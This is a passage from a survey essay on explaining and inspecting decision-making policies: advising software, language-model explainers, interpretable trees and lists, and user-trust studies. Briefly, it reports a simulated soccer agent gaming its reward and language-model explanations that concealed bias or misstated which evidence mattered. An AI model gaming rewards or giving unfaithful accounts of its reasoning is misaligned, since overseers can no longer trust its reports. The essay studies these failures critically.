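The program then counts the alternatives for which Δ is negative, which would be better first steps if a came next. If the count is zero, no alternative is better than the recommended action as a first step towards a. The program builds its argument from the next actions with the lowest count, and can add those with the second-lowest.

In the designers' example, the program recommends a course in program design. The count is 0 for software engineering and discrete mathematics, 1 for algorithm design and 2 for everything else. The values below are invented to produce those counts.

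| Next course | Program design first | Alternative A first | Alternative B first | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 20 | 17 | 15 | 0 |
| Discrete mathematics | 19 | 18 | 16 | 0 |
| Algorithm design | 17 | 18 | 14 | 1 |
| Any other course | 12 | 14 | 13 | 2 |

The student reads that program design will "best prepare" her for software engineering and discrete mathematics and will also prepare her for algorithm design. She does not learn that another course would prepare her better for algorithm design.

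The program's calculation also doesn't justify the word "prepare." V₂ includes the reward for the first course itself, so a course can come out ahead without helping the student in the next one. Suppose program design earns 3 points on average and calculus earns none, and discrete mathematics then earns 2.4 points after program design and 3.2 after calculus. Leaving out discounting and anything after the second course, the totals are 5.4 for program design and 3.2 for calculus. The student therefore reads that program design best prepares her for discrete mathematics, although calculus prepares her better.

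Sometimes the comparison gives no good reason for the best action. One cause is that V₂ fixes the second course in advance, whereas the policy makes that choice depend on the first grade. For example, a first course might reveal whether a student is suited to theory or to software, with each equally likely. The right follow-up is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing, so either fixed sequence is worth 5 on average. An alternative first course that leads to 6 points whatever she takes next beats both sequences, although the policy would earn 10 by choosing the follow-up after the grade.

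Dodson and colleagues expected such failures to be rare. When one occurs, the program gives a stock explanation that the action leads to the greatest expected reward. The method can also fail when positive and negative rewards cancel out within two steps, so the designers claim that it applies to other domains only if no reward is negative. This excludes many medical and industrial models, which penalise harm.

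### What happened to past students

The program adds evidence from student records, partly because people find comparisons with others natural. The designers had 2,693 grades in six courses, earned by 955 students who entered the university between 2001 and 2004. A "case" pairs one earlier grade with one later grade, such as an A in introductory programming followed by a B in program design.

One way to use past cases is to find one or two students whose transcripts almost match the current student's. The Kentucky records averaged fewer than three grades per student, too few for this method, and some states in the decision model had no matching student. The program instead groups all past students who share a single grade with the current student and calculates how that group did in the recommended course.

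Dodson and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures for a student who has good grades in introductory programming and calculus:

| Past students who took program design | Number | Good grades | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 650 | 300 | 46% |
| Good grade in introductory programming | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Good grade in calculus | 150 | 100 | 67% |

The paper gives the overall share as 0.47, but 300 out of 650 is 0.46. Both groups did better than that, so the program's message to the student is that either grade makes her more likely to get a good grade in program design.

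This evidence is easy to understand, and an adviser can check it against the records. But it only compares the student with other students, so it doesn't show whether program design is a better choice than other courses. A student with good grades may be likely to do well in every course on the list, in which case the figures are no reason to choose program design.

The program also selects evidence one-sidedly, keeping only the groups that did better than average. If our student had a poor grade in calculus, and only 30% of students with that grade did well in program design, the argument would mention her programming grade and leave out calculus. The method as described sets no minimum size for a group or a difference, so 11 good grades among 20 students would produce the same "more likely" as 130 among 200.

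### Phrases in place of probabilities

For the probability that an action leads to some result, the designers replaced numbers with a scale of phrases:

| Probability | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Very likely |
| Above 0.5 | Likely |
| Below 0.5 | Unlikely |
| Below 0.2 | Very unlikely |

They suggested adding "nearly certain" above 0.95 and "nearly impossible" below 0.05, since people are less likely to misread words at the extremes.

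To handle differences in how people read such phrases, Dodson and colleagues relied on research by Silja Renooij, who found that people largely agree on the order of the phrases and that their numerical readings vary less when they see the phrases in an ordered list. But a student who reads a single "likely" in a paragraph sees no list, so she may lose part of this benefit. The cut-offs also hide large differences and exaggerate small ones, since chances of 51% and 79% are both "likely" while 49% is "unlikely".

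Students seemed to like the approach. In a later survey, fewer than 8% of students in computing classes and none in psychology classes asked for more numbers and statistics. They may still have misjudged the chances, as the survey did not measure their accuracy.

### What students and advisers thought of the advice

The 2011 paper mentions only an informal trial with computer science students. The program's designers planned a larger study to compare "most convincing" arguments with "most coverage" explanations. *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising*, by Mattei, Dodson and colleagues, describes a survey they carried out in 2011–2012, after building the program, but gives no results for the planned comparison.

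The survey covered 65 students in introductory computer science classes, 130 in introductory psychology classes and 10 advisers. It was on paper, so nobody used the program. Participants read its advice for two fictional students, one with a grade average of about 3.5 and one struggling with a 2.3.

| | Computing classes | Psychology classes |
|---|---|---|
| Consider past students' results, preparation for later courses, or both | 47 of 62 (76%) | 104 of 130 (80%) |
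| Would often or always use the recommendations | 24 of 44 (55%) | 88 of 120 (73%) |

Mattei and colleagues take the first row as support for their method. It suggests that they chose the right topics for their sentences, but caring about preparation for later courses does not necessarily make a student better at judging a program's claim about it. Computing students were warier. The more technical among them asked how the designers had built the model and doubted that it could capture their preferences, much as the Waterloo students had.

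The advisers gave the advice a median of 4 out of 5 for correctness and 3 for clarity. Seven of the ten would rarely or never use the program or recommend it. One adviser saw "no need to put a computer between two humans that need to communicate". Seven advisers also ranked comparison with past students as the least important part of advising, although half or more of the students in each group said they considered it.

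Advisers thought less of the advice for the struggling student because the program could not cover whether she should change her major. The fault was in the model, which did not include changing majors as an action. A more persuasive paragraph about her next computing course would have made the problem worse.

Students also asked how long it would take them to graduate. To address this, Dodson, Mattei and colleagues (2013) added a calculation from past cases to the version presented in *An english-language argumentation interface for explanation generation with Markov decision processes*. In a sample sentence, the student reads that past students took software engineering and passed algorithm design within four semesters. The sentence does not include the share of past students who did so.

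### Persuasion and a wrong model

A program that chooses reasons because they are persuasive may get users to agree with bad advice. Dodson and colleagues reply that every statement their program makes is factual, and that the quality of the model is "irrelevant in the context of validating a method to generate explanations". They add that testing with users could help designers find faults in a model.

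The reply about model quality is reasonable for researchers testing a text generator, because they can check whether its sentences match the model without knowing whether the model matches the university. A student receives the model's advice and the argument for it together, so she cannot separate these two questions. If the model overstates her chances in program design, an accurate report of its estimate will still mislead her.

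The claim that every statement is factual is weaker than it looks. "Best prepares" can be false even within the model, as the calculus example shows, and true statements can also support bad choices. In the table of two-course sequences, Alternative A is the best start for algorithm design, so if the policy had wrongly recommended A, the program could have written that A will best prepare the student for algorithm design. Dodson and colleagues confirm that their method still produces consistent arguments for a policy that is not optimal, though perhaps less convincing ones. Khan's test of sufficiency at least rules out mistakes in solving the model.

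The Kentucky approach still has some merit. A complete justification is no use to a student who can't follow it, and human advisers also choose which reasons to give. An adviser can also more easily dispute a plain claim that one course prepares students for another than a discounted count of visits to a state. The designers could have kept these advantages and added the strongest reason against the recommendation, as Klein's WHY NOT command did.

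### Language models as explainers

The Kentucky program could write sentences only from templates that someone had supplied. Large language models don't need templates because they generate text one word or part of a word at a time, but they make it harder to know whether a reason they give has anything to do with the policy.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, first train a decision tree to imitate the policy, using only the states the policy met and the actions it took. To explain an action in a given state, they extract the path through the tree that leads to the action and ask a language model to explain the action from the rules on that path. For example, if an engineer robot in a simulated rescue moves east, it is probably exploring if the path checks only for unexplored rooms, but probably on its way to clear rubble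 if the path checks for rubble.

A human expert scored GPT-4's explanations for 20 states in which a robot following the exploring strategy had a long-term goal. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of them when it had the path, in eight when it had raw examples of the robot's behaviour, and in four when it had neither. Even with the path, it named the specific goal correctly in only five states. The language models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes. In a separate study, people predicted the robot's next actions more accurately after reading the explanations, but they struggled to recognise facts that a language model had made up.

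This method can go wrong in two ways. The text may misreport the tree, or the tree may choose the same action as the policy for different reasons. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness in a way that covers both, although the definition was written for language models explaining their own answers. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the factors it implies were influential match those that actually were. The paper's method identifies the actual influences by changing one factor in the question at a time and measuring the effect on the answer. It revealed some explanations that hid the influence of social bias and others that made misleading claims about which medical evidence had mattered.

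Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, build this kind of test into the explanation itself. When a user asks why a self-driving car changed lanes, a language model queries a traffic simulator. It might remove another car and rerun the scene. If the first car now stays in its lane, the other car was a reason for the change. After several rounds, the language model summarises the results. Johnson's Debrief tested hypothetical changes for its simulated pilots in much the same way, but using a language model removes the need for a fixed list of things to vary.

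Across ten driving scenarios and five language models, this raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% over the alternatives. Another language model judged the correctness, so the figure does not show that people would find the explanations more correct or notice the wrong ones. The simulator must also reproduce how every car would react, or the tests will identify the wrong causes.

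Some newer driving policies write out their reasons before they act. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a strict standard for judging those reasons. The policy describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre such as yielding, and then controls the car. Its text is faithful only if each stage depends on the one before and the policy actually uses the text to choose its action. If someone changed the written manoeuvre from "yield" to "turn right" and the car still yielded, the written manoeuvre would not be controlling the car.

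A language model also needs correct facts about the situation. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested this on seven small MDPs, including a slippery grid and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. They used a model checker, a program that analyses every reachable state, to compute the exact chance of success after each action. They then asked language models which action was best or worst, which of two states was safer, and whether success was still possible, and graded the answers automatically.

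A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized one 70%, while a very small one did worse than random guessing. All three were open-weight models and the tests favoured hard cases, so the figures don't show how often the strongest systems err on everyday questions. But an explanation usually makes several claims, and if each of three claims had an independent 85% chance of being right, all three would be right only 61% of the time. A language model that passes every test may still give the wrong reason for a particular policy's choice, because the tests ask about the best possible behaviour in each state, not about what that policy does. Gross and Spieker therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

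For a model like Kentucky's, a designer can avoid much of this risk by having an ordinary program calculate the probabilities and action values and using the language model only for the wording. She can then check each sentence against the numbers. A policy learned by trial and error may come without a model of its environment, which leaves her no exact answers to check against. Gross and Spieker argue that results on small MDPs indicate how far to trust the same language models when exact answers are unavailable, but success on a river-crossing puzzle is weak evidence that a language model will be reliable on a power plant.

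## Policies simple enough to inspect and tools for inspecting them

A designer who has a language model describe a policy still has to check that the description is true. She can avoid this by restricting the policy to one that a person can read in full, but the best readable policy may perform worse than the best policy overall.

### Trees and short formulas

A decision tree checks one condition of the state at a time. In the invented power plant, the tree for the feed-water valve policy needs two checks. If pressure is high, the policy closes the valve. If pressure is low, it opens the valve when generation is on and closes it when generation is off. An operator who reads the tree learns both conditions, whereas the relevant-variable method showed her only generation.

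An early reinforcement-learning program grew a decision tree as it learned. It began by treating the whole environment as a single state and kept statistics on every yes-or-no variable. When the action values differed significantly depending on one of these variables, the program split the tree on that variable and repeated the process in each branch. This method can produce very small trees, but it can miss variables that matter only in combination. For example, if the right action depends on whether two switches match, the average action values may be the same whether either switch is on or off.

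According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, researchers had used trees to represent transition probabilities, rewards and values. Early trees often stored such quantities instead of actions. Someone reading a tree of action values still has to compare the values to find the recommended action. Other methods averaged the predictions of many trees, so there was no single tree to read.

In *Policy search in a space of simple closed-form formulas*, Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues (2012) looked for policies that fit in one line. Each formula scores every available action, and the policy takes the one with the highest score. In an invented example, a student could score each course by multiplying her expected grade by the number of later courses the course unlocks. She would then take a course with an expected grade of 2 that unlocks two others, which scores 4, over a course with an expected grade of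 3 that unlocks one, which scores 3.

Many formulas give the same policy. For example, doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Maes and colleagues therefore represented each policy by its shortest formula. They treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate policy is a machine, and each trial gives a noisy measure of how good the policy is. They report that the method found efficient and interpretable policies on standard test problems. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* adds that the method cannot handle actions that vary continuously, such as how far to open a valve.

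In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) later evolved such formulas from recorded data. They expected industrial experts to be more willing to deploy a controller if its equations were simple enough to understand.

A formula can be fully visible and still tell a reader little. *ReShap* (2026) prints this one for a simulated moon lander:

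0.137 + 3.54x + 6.66y − 3.27vₓ + 37.1v_y − 4.07θ − 3.52ω + 6.20c_L + 4.52c_R

The variables describe the lander's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. Vertical speed, v_y, has by far the largest weight, but a reader cannot tell how much it matters without knowing how widely each variable ranges. Calculating the result by hand would not tell the reader how the lander will come down.

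### If-then lists for choosing a treatment

Doctors already use rules of the form "if this, then that". Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, had a computer learn such rules from clinical trials. From the records of 647 patients with chronic depression, it produced this list:

1. If the score for physical anxiety symptoms is above 1 and the score for slowed thinking is above 2, give the drug nefazodone.
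2. Otherwise, if the overall anxiety score is above 23 and the sleep disturbance score is above 2, give psychotherapy.
3. Otherwise, give both.

Each condition compares at most two variables with a threshold each. A doctor can stop as soon as a patient meets a condition, so she doesn't need the overall anxiety or sleep scores for a patient who meets the first one.

To find the list, the program needs to estimate how patients would have done under it, although the trial assigned their treatments at random. This is a form of off-policy evaluation. For each patient, the program calculates:

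- μ + (Y − μ) / ω, if she received the treatment the list recommends
- μ, if she received another treatment

Here μ is the outcome that a statistical model predicts for a patient under the recommended treatment, Y is her actual outcome, and ω is the probability that the trial gave her that treatment. The average over all patients estimates the list's value. With enough patients, this estimate is correct if either μ or ω is correct, and in a randomised trial the researchers know ω.

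The program tries every list with one condition, keeps the best, then adds conditions one at a time. It stops when the improvement is small compared with its estimated uncertainty, or when the list has ten conditions. Because it builds on its earlier choices, it may miss a better list that starts differently.

Zhang and colleagues compared their lists with a method that adds up weighted patient measurements. For depression, that method used 24 measurements and the list used four.

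| Test | List | Weighted sum | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score after treatment | 12.9 | 11.8 | Lower |
| Three-year disease-free survival, breast cancer | 0.65 | 0.66 | Higher |
| Simulated patients, best rule is a list | 2.78 | 2.53 | Higher |
| Simulated patients, best rule weighs four measurements | 2.89 | 3.37 | Higher |

In the simulations, whether readability reduced performance depended on the problem. A list did better where the true rule was itself a list, because that rule checked two measurements against separate thresholds, which a weighted sum cannot reproduce. It did clearly worse where the right treatment depended on a balance of four measurements. Patients treated according to the depression list, which Zhang and colleagues describe as high quality, would have ended up 1.1 points more depressed on average, and a doctor might reasonably prefer to collect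 the other 20 measurements.

The list also does not include the reasons for its recommendations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that patients with strong physical anxiety and impaired thinking may be unlikely to benefit from psychotherapy. That is plausible, but they proposed it after the computer had found the rule, much as Clancey had supplied reasons for MYCIN's rules. A doctor also cannot tell from the list which outcome the program optimised. It optimised only the depression score, although the researchers wanted a rule partly because the combined treatment is expensive and burdensome.

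This method covers a single decision. *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, Laber and colleagues, 2016) extended it to a sequence of decisions, with one list for each stage of treatment. A doctor can read each list separately, but the first may recommend a drug because of what the second will recommend later, and she has to work out that connection herself.

### When different states must share an action

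*Interpretable Policies for Dynamic Product Recommendations*, by Petrik and Luss (2016), gives a general definition of a readable policy for an MDP. The designer chooses a few simple attributes of the state, and a function θ gives the attributes of each state. A policy π counts as interpretable if it meets this condition for every pair of states:

If θ(s₁) = θ(s₂), then π(s₁) = π(s₂)

One example is a website that rents out sailboats. Each state combines the customer's type with the boat on the screen, but the policy may depend only on the boat. Staff can then read the policy as a table with one recommendation per boat. The website also needs this restriction because it cannot observe a customer's type.

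The restriction costs something whenever two states with the same attributes need different actions. In this invented example, customers spend 60% of their visits in state 1 and 40% in state 2:

| Policy | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action x in both | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Action y in both | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| x in state 1, y in state 2 | 10 | 9 | 9.6 |

The best shared action is x. It earns 6.8, so readability costs 2.8 points, or 29% of what the unrestricted policy earns.

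In a sequential problem, the action can also change how often each state occurs. Suppose recommending x attracts customers who prefer y, so state 1 makes up only 30% of visits. Action x then earns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, which makes y the better choice if y leaves the original shares unchanged. A designer relying on the old visitor records would wrongly choose x.

Petrik and Luss proved that finding the best interpretable policy is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. An ordinary MDP is much easier because, once the computer knows the values of later states, it can choose the best action for each state separately. In an interpretable policy, one choice applies to several states. With 25 boats and one recommendation for each, there are 25²⁵ possible tables, or about 9 × 10³⁴.

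The best interpretable policy may have to choose actions at random. In one example, a relevant recommendation gets a customer interested in a product, and she then buys it if the next recommendation is irrelevant. The website cannot tell whether she is interested yet. If it always makes relevant recommendations, she keeps browsing, and if it always makes irrelevant ones, she never becomes interested. Choosing between them at random eventually leads to a sale.

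Their algorithm searches only for policies without randomness. It uses the occupancy frequencies that Khan and colleagues had used for explanations. Let d(s) be how often the policy visits state s, and u(s, a) how often it takes action a there. For each set of attributes o, ψ(o, a) is 1 if the policy chooses a and 0 otherwise. The computer maximises the total reward, Σ u(s, a) · r(s, a), while making sure that the visits are consistent with the transition probabilities. States with the same attributes share an action if

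u(s, a) = ψ(θ(s), a) · d(s)

Like the constraint in Khan's method for revising a model, this multiplies two unknowns. Petrik and Luss replaced it with two linear conditions, where D(s) is an upper limit on d(s):

u(s, a) ≤ D(s) · ψ(θ(s), a)

u(s, a) ≥ d(s) − D(s) · (1 − ψ(θ(s), a))

The upper condition forces u to be 0 when ψ is 0, and the lower condition requires the policy to take action a on every visit when ψ is 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers exist.

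They tested the method on simulated customers, whose behaviour they modelled from 22,803 website visits. Each test used 25 products. A score of 0% meant as many sales as with no recommendations, and 100% meant as many as with a "clairvoyant" policy given every customer's type. Across the ten cases they list, the interpretable policy averaged about 62% after 50 minutes of computation. The usual approach of recommending whatever most appeals to people viewing the current product averaged 34%.

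The interpretable policy gave up roughly 38% of the gain possible for a clairvoyant policy. Readability accounts for only part of this loss, because no real website has the clairvoyant policy's information. A fairer comparison would use a complex policy that guesses a customer's type from her browsing, but Petrik and Luss did not test one. The solver also fell short in at least one case, reaching 57% where the usual approach reached 67%. Since the usual approach also gives one recommendation per product, the solver had missed a better readable policy.

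Petrik and Luss argue that people who understand a policy are more likely to trust it and to notice flaws in its model. They measured sales in a simulation, which doesn't test either claim.

### Watching a policy before using it

Designers can also inspect a policy by simulating what it would do. McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues (2015) built MDPvis for this purpose, and describe it in *Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization*. They retell a story from the computer scientist Andrew Ng about a simulated soccer player that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. The player's average reward looks excellent, but anyone who watches it for a few seconds can see that something is wrong.

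The main test case for MDPvis was a policy for deciding which forest fires to put out. The designer can change three groups of numbers on the screen:

- the rewards
- the settings of the simulator, such as how many years to simulate
- the policy's own weights, which determine how strongly each variable favours fighting a fire

She can then ask for a new optimal policy or simulate the current one. The tool displays many possible histories together. Bar charts show how a variable is distributed at one moment, and fan charts show how its range changes over the years. She can select the histories with the largest fires, look at maps of the forest in a single history, or display the difference between two policies.

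Forestry economists who built the fire model found several errors the first time they used the tool. Maps of the histories with the most extreme fires showed that fire never spread east or south from where it started. Rectangular areas of logging had hidden this in smaller fires. When the economists compared fighting every fire with letting every fire burn, the dates on which fires started differed slightly, although the policy should not affect them. The program drew random numbers in a different order under each policy, so the two policies were not compared under the same conditions.

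Adjusting the weights of the "optimised" policy by hand could also improve it, which meant that the optimiser was not working properly. McGregor and colleagues suspected a division by zero in its importance sampling. They also found that letting every fire burn did better than fighting every fire, the reverse of normal forestry practice, and treated this as either a fault in the model or a real finding. The live version of the tool, MDPVIS, describes the rewards as timber harvests and the costs as money spent on fighting fires. If nothing else counts, a policy earns no reward for protecting a town from smoke.

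McGregor and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. The economists co-authored the paper and worked alongside the student who wrote the tool, and nobody counted how many errors they would have found without it. But the errors were real, and reading the policy would not have revealed that fire could not spread east. Simulation can still miss a disaster too rare to occur in the histories the designer looks at.

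### Restrict the policy or explain a better one

The argument for a readable policy is that people can inspect all of it. A doctor with the depression list can see the entire rule and predict what it will recommend for any patient, whereas a student who reads one of Khan's explanations has to trust the program's selection of reasons.

The argument for explaining a policy afterwards is that the designer can keep the best policy she has. In the two-state example, a readable policy scores 2.8 points less on every visit than the unrestricted one. A medical policy that helps fewer patients so that doctors can read it needs a strong justification.

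The case for the list depends on how much value it loses. For breast cancer, errors in the data could easily outweigh a difference of one percentage point in estimated survival, and doctors may catch some of those errors by reading the list. For the simulated patients whose treatment depended on four measurements, the list was a worse rule. A designer can measure the loss by computing both policies and comparing their values before choosing one.

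Neither simple policies nor inspection tools protect users from a wrong model. A one-line rule to let every fire burn is easy to read, but it may come from a simulator in which fire spreads in only two directions. The rule may even seem more trustworthy because it is clear.

### Extracting a tree from a network

As neural networks became dominant in reinforcement learning, designers increasingly tried to turn trained networks into something readable. They ran the network, recorded its action in each state, and fit a small decision tree to these examples. The tree's mistakes led to states the network had never visited, so the designers also ran the tree, recorded the action the network would have taken in each new state, and fit the tree again. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods* (2018) used data from a successful policy to train small groups of trees on two simple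 control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart.

The readable policy that agrees most often with a good policy is not always the best readable policy. Suppose action y in state 2 of the earlier example gives a reward of 30 instead of 9. The network takes x in state 1 and y in state 2. A copy that must use one action in both states will take x, because this agrees with the network on 60% of visits, and its average reward will be 6.8. Taking y would agree on only 40% of visits but give an average reward of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 30 = 14.4. Designers can reduce this problem by weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses.

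*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) argues for learning a readable policy directly, because the learning program can at least reach the best policy of that form. But it also notes that, until then, copying another policy was the only way researchers had obtained trees small enough to read.

A designer who has extracted a decision tree from a network can use it in place of the network and accept any loss in reward. She can also keep the network and show people the tree as an explanation, but the two may disagree. If they agree on 95% of steps and the disagreements are independent, they will agree throughout a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time.

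Researchers still often judge how readable a policy is without asking people to read it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) copies high-scoring networks into simpler policies and translates them all into one programming language, with every operation written out. It then uses two automatic measures as stand-ins for "simulatability", or how easily a person could work out the policy's action. Researchers can then compare many kinds of policy, but a person who can carry out every operation may still not understand the strategy.

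In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues introduced LEAPS, a system that writes its policy as a short program. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, users managed to analyse these programs and modify them to earn a higher reward. This is better evidence of understanding than a rating of how clear the program looked, because users had to predict what their changes would do.

### Summaries of what a policy does

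When no readable version of a policy is good enough, a designer can show users selected examples of its behaviour. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, proposed doing this before the policy is used, so that people can choose between systems or decide how much freedom to give one. Khan's method, by contrast, explains one decision at a time.

Choosing which states to show is difficult. Amir and colleagues suggest comparing the action values within a state. If a student's possible course pairs are worth between 49 and 51, her choice hardly matters, but if they range from 5 to 56, a bad choice can be far worse than the best one, and the state belongs in the summary. Unlike the spread used in the relevant-variable method, this spread measures how much the choice of action matters. A summary should also leave out near-duplicates and include both common and rare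 states. In preliminary work, such summaries helped people choose between systems.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the whole policy as a diagram. Their program first groups states by the action the policy takes. Within each group, it measures the importance of every yes-or-no variable f:

importance = |q₁ − q₀| · √(p₁ · p₀)

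Here q₁ and p₁ are the average value and the share of the states where f is true, and q₀ and p₀ are the same quantities for the states where f is false. The program splits the group on the most important variable and continues until no variable's importance exceeds a chosen limit.

In the invented power plant, the policy closes the valve in three states, with values of 14, 9 and 8. If all three are equally common, the importance of generation is (14 − 8.5) × √(1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 2.6 and that of pressure is about 0.9, so the program splits the group by generation. With a limit of 1, it then stops, leaving two boxes for closing the valve and one for opening it. Arrows between the boxes show how likely the plant is to move from one to another, so an operator can see what usually happens next. These probabilities are averages over all the states in a box and may be wrong for a particular state. Two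 states can also end up in the same box because their values are similar, even if the reasons for those values are quite different.

*TLdR*, by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, summarises a policy by its landmarks, the facts that must become true every time the policy reaches its goal. For a trip to the airport, the summary might list reaching the station, the shuttle stop, the airport and the gate, then boarding. Landmarks hold on every branch, which partly solves the problem that a policy has no single causal chain. The summary leaves out anything that happens on only some branches, such as what to do if the shuttle is late. In user studies, people tended to pick landmarks when they summarised a policy.

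Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, describes a method in which a language model writes the summary from records of the policy's behaviour. The method summarises long records in stages and combines several drafts into one. The summaries closely matched experts' analyses, and users strongly preferred them to demonstrations of selected behaviour, but this preference doesn't show that readers could predict the policy's actions any better. Admoni warns that the more abstract and fluent a summary becomes, the harder it is to tell whether it reflects what the policy does. Some claims are easy to test by simulation. If a summary describes a robot as avoiding rubble, for example, a designer can run the policy a thousand times and count the collisions.

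## Whether explanations gave users well-founded trust

A designer who doubts an explanation can run the policy many times and count the outcomes, but a student deciding whether to register for recommended courses has only one recommendation and its explanation. The explanation is useful to her if it helps her decide well, but most early user studies measured something easier to measure.

### Four possible effects of an explanation

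A user may like an explanation, understand it, follow the advice that comes with it, or follow the advice only when it is right. Her trust is well founded only if she accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. Early studies often did not distinguish these effects. A doctor can like a clear paragraph that teaches her nothing. She can understand how a program reached its advice and reject the advice for that reason. She can also follow everything the program recommends because its explanations sound competent.

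Suppose a program gives 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions, and 80 of them are right. These invented figures compare users who see no explanation with users who see one of two kinds:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 48 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Total accepted | 60 | 90 | 78 |
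| Share of accepted advice that is right | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 56 | 74 | 86 |

The persuasive explanations raise acceptance from 60% to 90% for both right and wrong advice, so users are no better at telling right advice from wrong. The informative explanations raise acceptance of right advice by the same amount but halve acceptance of wrong advice. A researcher who counted only how often users followed the program would rank the persuasive explanations higher, because users follow 90% of all advice with them and 78% with the informative ones.

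Persuasion can still do some good, because most of this program's advice is right, but that depends on how much harm a mistake does. If accepting right advice gains one point and accepting wrong advice loses L points, the persuasive explanations change the total by 24 − 6L, so they do harm when L is above 4. A shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but the wrong drug may harm a patient far more than the right one would have helped.

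Lehner, Mullin and Cohen studied a similar problem in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (1989). They concluded that the usefulness of a program's advice depends heavily on whether users can identify the contexts in which they or the program are likely to be wrong. If they can't, considering the advice and sometimes overriding it is counterproductive.

In a simple case, the program is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the user alone is right on 60, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 44 questions, of which the program is right on 32 and the user on 12. If she always follows the program, she gets 80 right. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she gets 70. To do better than 80, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrides the program, although the program is right in nearly three-quarters of their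 disagreements.

Lehner and his co-authors also showed that a user can do worse with a program's help than alone, even if the program is much better than she is. In this example, that would happen only if she accepted wrong advice more than 2.7 times as readily as right advice.

Wrong advice has misled experienced users. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2003 experiment in which Tsai and colleagues gave physicians computer advice on reading electrocardiograms. The physicians became more accurate when the advice was correct, but far less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong.

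### Explanations that made advice more acceptable

Developers had been building explanations into expert systems for about twenty years before researchers had much evidence of how these affected users. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports a laboratory study in which 20 practising auditors evaluated an expert system's output. The study compared three types of explanation: a trace of the program's steps, a justification of those steps, and an account of its overall strategy.

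Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications did the most to change the auditors' attitudes. This supports Clancey and Swartout, who had argued that users need the reasons behind a rule as well as the rule itself. But the sample was small, and the study measured only acceptance. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to other fields where decisions require judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In such fields, a user who accepts a wrong conclusion because of a good justification may never find out that it was wrong.

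Some users are also impressed simply because advice comes from a computer. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) reports that, in an experiment with 84 people, participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice appeared as if-then rules and they believed it came from an expert system. MYCIN presented its reasoning in the same form, so a doctor might have trusted its rules partly because of how they looked.

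In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) studied people who received wrong advice. He used the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people sometimes weigh the content of an argument and sometimes rely on cues such as the reputation of its source. About half of his participants agreed with the wrong advice every time. These participants reported less mental effort than those who disagreed at least once, and remembered less of the material. Dijkstra concluded that they had trusted the system and hardly studied its advice.

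An explanation can't help someone who doesn't read it, but Dijkstra did not assign people to study the advice closely or casually, so the experiment doesn't prove that more effort would have led them to catch the errors. People who knew more about the subject may have found the advice more interesting and easier to dispute.

A different kind of explanation tells users in advance why a system might make mistakes. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even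 when this was unwarranted.

This experiment comes close to the persuasive column of the invented table. If users learn that an aid sometimes mistakes the shadow of a tree for a person, they have an excuse for each error they see and may keep relying on the aid after they should have stopped. The same fact could help them if they used it to check slides with trees more carefully, but knowing that a type of error exists does not ensure that they will look for it.

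### Testing what users understand

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 participants examples of a system that made decisions from sensor readings. Some also saw explanations of why the system had acted as it did, and others of why it had not done something else. The researchers then directly tested how well participants understood the system.

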